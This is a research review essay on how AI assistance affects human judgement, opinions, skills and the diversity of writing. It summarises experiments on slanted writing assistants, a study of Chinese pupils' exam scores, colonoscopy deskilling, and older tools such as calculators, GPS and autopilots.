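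In Beck's experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more figures that were right. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Neither team assigned people to be sceptical, so sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Fewer than half of Beck's participants had completed the attitude survey, which came a week or more before the task.

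Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A reviewer can check that two numbers match without knowing much about the subject, but she needs that knowledge to see that a correctly copied number measures the wrong thing. Reviewers who lose that knowledge or never acquire it will probably still catch typing errors but miss more serious ones.

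Beck and colleagues also varied how they set up the task. Offering some people a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Nor did it matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. They asked some participants to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and these participants rejected fewer figures. Beck and colleagues present this as evidence that extra work discourages people from correcting AI. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Requiring extra work to disagree can thus make people accept errors, but it can also stop them from rejecting correct answers.

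### Writing assistants that change opinions

A puzzle has a right answer, so it is clear when the AI has misled someone. Its influence is harder to notice when it helps people write about their own opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Half of these people had an assistant that the researchers had set to argue that social media is good, and the other half had one set to argue that it is bad.

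People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those with no assistant to argue in favour of social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Copying to save time does not fully explain this, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, though smaller than among those who rushed.

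In a survey afterwards, 35% of participants who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Each assistant shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations. Few people noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

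In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation by replaying writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a similar assistant and analysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions often appeared before writers had decided what to say, so they judged the assistant's idea instead of coming up with their own. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Another had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

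Writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion. They did reject suggestions they disagreed with, but it is much easier to agree with a sentence than to think of it. Bhat and colleagues counted topics and found that people wrote more about subjects the assistant had raised, even in the parts they wrote themselves. This helps explain the 2023 result but doesn't independently confirm it, because most of the data are the same.

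Two later experiments with over 2,500 people, which some of the same researchers published in March 2026, provide better confirmation. They covered more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This was true even of people who accepted none of the suggestions, though one would expect them to end up further from the AI's position, because people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less from it. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes, as chatbot disclaimers do, did little to protect them.

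In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. The experiments show what a company or government could do with a writing tool, but ordinary assistants may have weaker effects or push different users in different directions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political questions, then were given versions drafted by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT to edit until they reflected the participants' opinions. Participants changed the AI's draft only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and the writers as 7.8 points more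 confident.

Most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. The researchers warned another group about this tendency before they edited the draft and again before they chose a version, but the warnings had no reliable effect on either decision. Some of these writers may have had good reason to accept seeming more extreme, because in about half of the cases where people preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had. The study shows that people will put their names to a shifted opinion, but Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether the writers' beliefs later changed.

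### Making people think first

If warnings don't work, designers could change when and how the AI's answer appears. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments with slanted assistants, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A program could enforce that order by hiding its answer until the user has given their own.

In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI system's answer and could change their own. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 33% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, because the tasks were different and the 80% includes people who would have given the AI's answer anyway. To find out whether answering first helps,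 researchers have to compare it with seeing the AI's answer straight away on the same task.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of showing AI suggestions to 199 people who were answering questions about meals. The AI was simulated. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, though people still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed it least.

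Delays use up time as well as goodwill. A 30-second wait before each of 40 answers a day adds 20 minutes, whether or not any of the answers is wrong. The bookkeeper would gain almost nothing from that time while her adviser was 90% accurate. People can also spend the delay looking at their phones instead of thinking. In the 2023 writing experiment, the assistant influenced slower writers less, but they had chosen to take longer, and forcing others to wait may not have the same effect.

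In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and gave more correct answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. For this to work outside the laboratory, the system has to express uncertainty mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges everything, users will learn to ignore the hedging, and if it states its errors confidently, they may trust those errors more.

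Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*. They propose having several AI systems argue against one another and letting the user decide, but they haven't tested this. Users would have to read more and might pick the most fluent argument.

Developers could instead remove the slant before the text reaches the user. Röttger and colleagues first told the AI to preserve the writer's position, which made no clear difference. They then trained a separate model to choose, from several AI drafts, one that changed the writer's apparent position less. This reduced the distortion, but writers were less willing to accept the chosen drafts. A company competing for users therefore has little reason to adopt this remedy or forced delays voluntarily. The case for them is strongest where a mistake would harm someone other than the user, as in a hospital or a benefits office,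 because an employer or regulator there can require a design that users dislike.

### Beyond a single session

Most of these participants worked online for a few dollars and used the AI for less than an hour. Jakesch's participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes. People doing a survey for pay may copy an answer they would check if they were choosing their own mortgage. But they may be more attentive than an employee who has already reviewed about two hundred AI summaries that week. Shaw and Nave got similar results in person and online, so the recruitment method is less likely to explain them, but none of their participants had much to lose.

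These experiments also gave people little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Someone who has used the same chatbot for a year may know that it is good at grammar and unreliable on local bus times. In the laboratory, people used an unfamiliar system that was wrong about half the time or nearly always, and most never learned which answers were wrong. A commercial chatbot that is right far more often gives people more reason to trust it but less practice at catching mistakes, so repeated use could make them either more discerning or more complacent.

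It is also unclear whether the shift in opinions lasts, because Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about social media within minutes of the writing task. The shift might disappear after a week or a conversation with a friend who disagrees. It might also grow if the same assistant helps with every email and essay for years, even if it doesn't deliberately argue for a view, as chatbots built for political persuasion do. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks or months later.

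## Skills followed over months and years

Studies that follow people for months or years can detect slow losses that short experiments miss. Almost none assign AI use at random, so researchers have to rule out other reasons why people who took up AI changed. The largest of these studies, from China, found much bigger losses than most experiments.

### Chinese pupils and their homework

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) covers 26,811 secondary pupils in one county in central China. It combines 30 months of school records, from September 2022 to June 2025, with a survey asking pupils when they first used generative AI. Hardly any had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by June 2025. The records cover monthly closed-book exams, entrance exams, homework scores and the time between opening an assignment and submitting it. The researchers had records only from each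 pupil's current school, so only the 8,466 pupils in the final year of junior or senior high school have data for the whole period.

About six months after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their exam scores were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores was largest in social sciences (27%), followed by mathematics and the sciences (22%), English (17%) and Chinese (9%). It was 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week and 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

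Strömberg and colleagues made these estimates using difference-in-differences. They compared the change in AI users' scores with the change over the same months among pupils who never used AI. They did this separately for each month in which pupils started using AI, then averaged the results. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between the groups, such as richer parents, and of anything that affects everyone, such as a hard exam. It can't remove the effect of something else that happens to a pupil at about the time she starts using AI.

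The entrance exams for high school and college are harder to analyse because pupils take each one only once, so the researchers used a pupil's last monthly exam before starting AI as the "before" score. On average, AI users did about 7% worse than expected on both entrance exams. The losses were much larger, at 24% for high school and 18% for college, among pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier. A slow decline makes sense, because these exams cover several years of work, and a pupil who took up AI in January had learned most of the material without it. But the evidence for it comes from comparing early starters with late starters, who may differ in other ways, rather than from repeated entrance scores for the same pupils.

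Homework times suggest how the losses came about. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% took less, and those who took less time had very high homework scores but very low exam scores. Strömberg and colleagues concluded that these pupils were outsourcing their homework, though they had no record of what anyone typed into a chatbot. AI users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. These AI users hadn't been better pupils beforehand, but their homework scores were higher than the non-users', which suggests that they were using AI for homework.

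This doesn't prove that AI is harmless to anyone who keeps studying. Nobody assigned these pupils to keep up their homework time, and they may have had stricter parents or used AI for only a few assignments. The most studious users were also too few to support any conclusion. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay that strongly opposes AI in schools, reports from figures Strömberg sent by email that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on their homework, each in a single month.

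Spending less time on homework can't easily explain the whole drop in scores either. Pupils saved two to three hours a week out of 42 to 44 hours of lessons and homework, or 5% to 6% of their study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues argue that homework is unusually effective practice, and that pupils who outsource it probably outsource other tasks and get less out of lessons. If they are wrong, something other than AI may have caused part of the drop.

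### How far to trust the Chinese figures

The comparison depends on when each pupil started using AI, which pupils reported from memory in a single survey in June 2025. Teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps, but nobody knows how many did. If many pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before those dates, and they didn't. Any pupils who hid their AI use from a survey sent by their own teachers would have been counted in the comparison group, making the estimated loss too small.

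The earliest dates are hard to believe, however. Some pupils said they had started in September or October 2022, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November 2022, and pupils in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban. Doubao, one of the chatbots they used most, came out in August 2023. These pupils may have misremembered, or may have been thinking of older Chinese homework apps that find answers from a photograph.

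Two of the study's main findings rely on these early starters. The first is that the loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. The 25% figure comes from pupils who said they had started before ChatGPT existed or around its release. The second is the entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24%, which come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023, before Doubao was available. If the five-month loss really did shrink, pupils or teachers may have been adapting. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar decline within one group of early starters, so a change in who was using AI doesn't fully explain it.

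Pupils who took up AI and pupils who never did were similar in sex, family background and earlier exam scores, and their scores had moved in parallel beforehand. But some other event could still have led a pupil both to use AI and to do worse at school. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, gives the example of parents leaving home to find work. Demombynes expects such events to explain very little of the result, because scores almost never fell by 20% among pupils who weren't using AI. Strömberg and colleagues found only five such cases. The comparison could also be biased if pupils who avoid AI are more determined. By 2025 only about one pupil in five had never used it, and the determination to avoid it when most classmates didn't might also keep a pupil's scores up as courses get harder.

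The size of the loss is the main reason for caution. The reported fall in monthly exam scores, 1.4 standard deviations (SD), would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Part of this comes from averaging seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread between pupils and so makes the same fall larger in SD. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD, enough to take the same pupil to about the 20th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss is close to the 17% loss in the Turkish experiment with a plain chatbot. But the Turkish loss was 0.19 SD, so the Chinese loss in mathematics was more than four times as large by that measure.

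The records also need checking. Only five pupils without AI had such a fall in their scores, which is surprising because teenagers fall ill, lose interest and have trouble at home. The data list about half the families as earning less than 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month, although the county's annual output per person is nearly $6,000. An error in the income figures wouldn't invalidate the exam scores, but other researchers should examine the data before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

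The direction of the result is more credible than its size. Heavier users lost more. The loss was also just as large in exams with the same questions for every school in the county, so it can't have been caused by teachers changing their own exams.

### Schools and students in the United States

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) reports almost no effect on test scores in the United States. The paper compares places by how much ChatGPT activity dropped when schools closed for the summer in 2023 and 2024. Where it dropped most, schoolwork presumably accounted for more of the use. If using ChatGPT for schoolwork harmed learning, test scores in those places should have been lower than usual. Scores were not lower in any subject, or among either strong or weak pupils.

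The method measures the share of an area's ChatGPT use that is for education, including by university students, but not how many pupils copy their homework. A regional average can also hide large losses among some pupils if others gain. The summer dip disappeared in 2025, probably because people were using ChatGPT more for personal matters, so the method no longer works.

The American and Chinese results conflict less than they seem to, because the American study ends before most of the damage found in the Chinese one occurred. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the whole county's average exam score by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, when most pupils hadn't yet started using it. They put the figure at 9.9% by June 2025.

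*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.2 million exercises from ALEKS, the mathematics platform mentioned earlier, over ten years ending in 2025. It compares word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with graph problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, but didn't change in grade 5, the youngest group. In a separate set of placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

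This is good evidence that students were using AI on the platform, but the evidence that they learned less is much weaker. The evidence on learning comes from 6,698 answers in supervised tests that place students in university mathematics courses. The odds of solving a word problem fell by an estimated 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%. A student who used to solve 80% of these problems might therefore now solve between 69% and just under 80%.

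In unsupervised tests, the odds of a right answer rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI explains both a fall under supervision and a rise without it. But two causes together could produce the same pattern. Students may have used AI to cheat when nobody was watching, and those whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted may have found word problems harder because they require more reading. The researchers also measured study time in a different group of students from those who took the placement tests, so the data can't show whether students who rushed their exercises went on to do worse. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

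### Doctors who found fewer growths

Pupils who outsource their homework mostly fail to acquire skills. Researchers have studied colonoscopy to see whether AI makes experts lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

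*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Whether doctors used the AI depended on the date, so they still did some examinations without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per patient didn't change, though these more dangerous growths were rare.

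A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed at the same time could have caused it. Later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't fully adjust for the reason for each colonoscopy, which was missing for 37% of patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that other factors might explain the result. Workload is an obvious possibility, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from afterwards, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have had less time to look. The study had no comparison group of similar centres that hadn't introduced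 AI, which would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

Doctors may also have shifted their attention instead of losing a skill. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who can count on AI to spot growths might concentrate on examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They argued that this is safe only if hospitals keep up the skills doctors need when the AI fails, and proposed regular practice with it switched off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work hypothesis-generating. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, but Budzyń and colleagues noted that these trials would have exaggerated the benefit if doctors in them did worse than usual whenever the AI was off.

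A larger study from Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
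|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. But when differences between patients were taken into account, neither group was clearly better or worse after they had AI than before.

The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, who may never have relied on it, and the study excluded the smallest polyps. The experienced group's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. Neither study had a comparison group, and the less experienced Norwegian doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden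 a loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concluded that existing studies don't establish the size or duration of any harm from relying on AI. The review assessed the Polish study but not the Norwegian study. The Norwegian study further weakens the case for lasting harm.

### Calculators and satellite navigation

Calculators have been studied for longer than AI. When they reached schools in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would never learn arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally became slightly better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was grade 4, at about age nine, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 later studies and found no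 harm to pupils' skills, even when they took tests without calculators.

These pupils were still learning arithmetic, so the studies show that calculators can supplement teaching, but not that they can replace it. Many schools kept some work calculator-free, and England stopped allowing calculators in its national tests for 11-year-olds in 2014. Few adults now need to do long division by hand, but they still need to notice wrong answers. In 2019 Mark LaCour and colleagues gave university students an on-screen calculator that secretly added 15% to some answers. Very few students became suspicious, though those with better number skills were more likely to, so arithmetic remained useful for checking the calculator's answers.

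The evidence on satellite navigation is more worrying but much weaker. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported testing 50 regular drivers on finding their way through virtual environments without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime. The heavier users didn't think they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that they used GPS because they got lost easily. But people may misjudge their sense of direction, and a result from 13 people could easily be due to chance.

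Most drivers can manage without this skill as long as their phones work, but it still matters to navies because an enemy can jam GPS signals. The US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them. Adults can also build spatial knowledge through training. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed 79 people who were trying to memorise London's streets to become taxi drivers. Part of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, grew in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who never trained.

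### Autopilots

Aviation has the best evidence on experts who hand over a skill they once used daily. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying seemed to lose more of these thinking skills.

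Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found in 2016 that manual flying skills can fade too. They had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The pilots weren't randomly assigned to routes, but airlines typically move pilots between fleets by seniority, so it is unlikely that less skilled pilots had been sorted into long-haul flying.

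Lives can still depend on these skills. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew didn't recognise that the plane had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. But flying has become much safer as automation has spread, so airlines kept using autopilots. Airlines already tested pilots regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights.

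### Search engines and memory

The best-known claim about search engines comes from a 2011 paper by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought it would save the statements remembered fewer than those who thought it would erase them. In another, people took longer to name the colour of computer-related words after being asked hard questions, which suggests the questions had made them think of computers.

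Colin Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce the second result when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Guido Hesselmann found no conclusive evidence for it in 2020. The result about saved statements has more support. Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found in 2021 that people remembered saved information less well, but only if they had first seen that the saving worked reliably.

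Even that result doesn't show that anyone's memory has got worse. People put less effort into remembering something they expect to find again. This can be useful. Storm and Sean Stone found in 2015 that people who saved one file before studying another remembered the second better. None of these experiments followed people for years to see whether they became worse at remembering things they couldn't look up. Remembering facts still matters for judging new claims, because a reader who knows nothing about a subject may not realise there is anything to look up.

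### How far the older cases apply to AI

The evidence on older tools is somewhat reassuring. Calculators did little measurable harm where schools kept teaching arithmetic, and the search-engine findings were weaker than they first appeared. The Chinese study also made headlines before anyone had repeated it, so its exact figures deserve the same caution. The evidence on pilots is less reassuring, because they kept their manual flying skills better than their ability to track a situation and work out what had gone wrong. The work people give chatbots is usually closer to that kind of thinking.

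The older tools also left people with other ways to notice mistakes. A driver whose satnav sends her down a farm track can see that the road is wrong, and someone who knows roughly what his shopping should cost can catch a slip on a calculator. A student who asks AI to explain a historical event, weigh the evidence and write the conclusion may be able to check the answer only with knowledge she would have gained by doing the work herself. This is less of a problem when mistakes show up quickly, as when a program crashes.

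A chatbot's breadth is also an advantage, because it can write a student's essay but can also question the student about it, whereas a satnav can't teach anyone to read a map. The Chinese pupils had free tutoring tools but mostly chose quick answers, which suggests that making tutoring available achieves little by itself. A school could shift pupils towards tutoring by giving more weight to exams taken without AI.

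Protecting a skill has usually required an institution to make people practise it. Airlines pay for simulator sessions because regulators require them and crashes are expensive. Hospitals could schedule colonoscopies without AI for similar reasons. Someone who uses AI at home for letters, medical questions and decisions about money has no institution to make her practise, and doing all of these regularly without AI would use up much of the time it saves. She would have to choose a few to keep doing herself, without knowing which ones she will later need.

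## Measurements of diversity in writing, ideas and research

People's work can become more alike even if nobody loses a skill. Tests of what each person can do alone would not detect this change, so researchers have to compare people's texts with one another to find out whether AI causes it.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most researchers use a program that turns each text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The program has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, explain the idea with three products for students: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. Their lists contain 512 numbers each, but three invented numbers per product are enough to show the arithmetic:

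- Book holder: 3, 4, 0
- Laptop riser: 4, 3, 0
- Bottle strap: 0, 3, 4

The cosine similarity of two products is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions on their lists, adding the results, and dividing the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 5 for all three products. The book holder and the laptop riser score (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 0.96. The score is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The book holder and the strap score 0.48, and the riser and the strap 0.36, so the average for the set is 0.60. If a tablet stand with the list 5, 0, 0 replaced the strap, the average would rise to 0.79.

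Researchers calculate this average for people who used AI and for people who didn't. A higher average in the AI group is their usual evidence of homogenisation. The scores depend on the embedding program and the task, so a score of 0.4 in one study can't be compared with one of 0.8 in another.

Differences in style can affect the measure as well as differences in content. If AI only corrected everyone's grammar and smoothed their sentences, similarity might rise even if people's ideas were as varied as before. Terwiesch and colleagues checked for this by having an AI model rephrase all 400 product ideas in their study, including those from people. Between 80% and 90% of the gap between human and AI ideas remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves.

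Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of disagreement. A letter that supports a new bridge and a letter that opposes it may score as very similar because both discuss traffic, cost and the river. Ten letters that support the bridge for the same reason may score as less similar if one is a joke and another a poem. And because the score is an average, a few unusual ideas among many common ones may barely change it, even though they may be the ones a society most needs to keep.

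### Writing and brainstorming with AI

An early and influential experiment found that AI improved individual stories while making them more alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A randomly chosen third worked alone. The others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI.

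Stories by people who could request up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) than stories by people working alone. Less creative writers gained the most, and the most creative gained almost nothing. But access to AI ideas also made stories more similar to the average of the others in their group, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and 0.7 points with up to five. The least and most typical stories by people working alone were 8.1 points apart, so the shift was about a tenth of that range.

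In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed five brainstorming experiments in which some people used ChatGPT. Ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from the Mack Institute, where two of the three work. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without ChatGPT was unique, while 94% of the ideas from people with it overlapped with someone else's, and nine of them independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

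Moon, Green and Kushlev also found a large difference, though in a less realistic comparison, between college admissions essays by applicants and essays that GPT-4 wrote by itself. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports that the human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the collection as GPT-4's did. This shows what might happen if every applicant submitted the chatbot's essay unchanged. Most applicants would presumably add something about their own lives, and the comparison can't show how much variety that would restore.

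An overall average can also hide who is changing. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly by moving the Indian participants towards Western styles. Someone who typed "S" to name the Bollywood actor Shah Rukh Khan might see Shaquille O'Neal or Scarlett Johansson suggested. The Americans saved more time, presumably because they had less to correct. The rise in similarity alone would not reveal that the Indian participants' writing had changed more, because it could have been the same if both groups had changed equally.

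Texts can become more similar without the people who write them becoming more similar. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) separated the sentences people wrote from those an AI assistant supplied. Essays written with the assistant were more alike, mainly because of the assistant's sentences. The parts people wrote themselves were as varied as before.

The evidence is less clear on whether the effect lasts after people stop using AI. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which people first generated ideas with or without AI, then worked alone. People who saw AI-written lists of strategies came up with more similar ideas while they had this help, and the variety of ideas still differed between the groups when they worked alone. The paper raises the concern that people may keep thinking in the frameworks AI gave them. But the Middlebury experiment found no such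 effect a week later.

### Why the Middlebury essays stayed varied

Contractor and Reyes found no convergence even in the essays students wrote while they had AI. Among students without AI, the average similarity of two essays on the same question was 0.788. Access to AI changed this average by 0.003, well within what chance could produce. The measure could detect differences in content, since essays on different topics averaged only 0.16 and essays on different questions within the same topic averaged 0.72.

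Contractor and Reyes suggest that brainstorming leads people to the same AI suggestions, while an essay question allows many good answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because Doshi and Hauser's writers had even more freedom and their stories still became more alike.

The shared reading may matter more. Middlebury students with the same topic all received the same introductory text. Essays written without AI already had an average similarity of 0.814 to the introductory text on their topic, so AI may have had little variety left to remove.

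The students also let AI do relatively little of the writing. A detection program classified about 29% of the text as AI-written in the group with AI, and 6.6% in the group without it. If passages from the group with AI were paired at random, both would be AI-written in only about 8% of pairs (0.29 × 0.29). Even if those pairs were 0.05 more similar than the rest, average similarity would rise by only 0.004. By contrast, a plot taken from AI affects the whole story, even if the writer writes every word herself.

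Other experiments also suggest that the effect depends on what people ask AI to do. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), people wrote very short stories and proposed explanations for puzzles such as stars disappearing from the night sky one by one. Texts that AI wrote alone were the least varied. When AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the explanations were more varied than those from people without AI, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), AI narrowed people's ideas when it led the work or made suggestions.

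*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* examined what stories were about. As AI took on more of the creative work, the average number of genres in each story rose from 3.45 without AI to 4.07 where AI did the most. But fewer stories drew on the writer's own experience, and more were fantasy, crime or science fiction. Readers would probably find such a story richer, but they would learn less about the writers' lives from the collection as a whole.

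### How variety changes as more people use AI

In most experiments, everyone in the AI group can use AI. Outside the laboratory some people use it and others don't, and the mixture can be more varied than either group. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the variety of a mixed population from three kinds of pairs. If a share *x* of people use AI, the average difference between two texts is

(1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*,

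where *H* is the average difference between two texts written without AI, *A* between two written with it, and *M* between one of each.

Suppose *H* is 0.50, *A* is 0.30 and *M* is 0.55, with *M* the highest because AI users write in a way that others don't. Variety is 0.50 when nobody uses AI and rises to 0.51 when 20% of people do. It then falls to 0.39 at 80% and 0.30 when everyone does. A survey taken early in the spread of AI could therefore find no loss, or even a gain, just before a decline.

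In the experiment itself, variety generally fell as the share of AI users rose, while the average quality of the texts improved. In several cases where people used a mix of AI models and personas, variety was highest when only some people used AI. Nguyen and colleagues simulated these shares by mixing texts from different groups. They didn't observe people deciding whether to use AI, and people who choose to avoid it may write differently from people assigned to work without it.

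### Different chatbots, similar answers

People could use different chatbots and still get similar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 AI models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each of 100 requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

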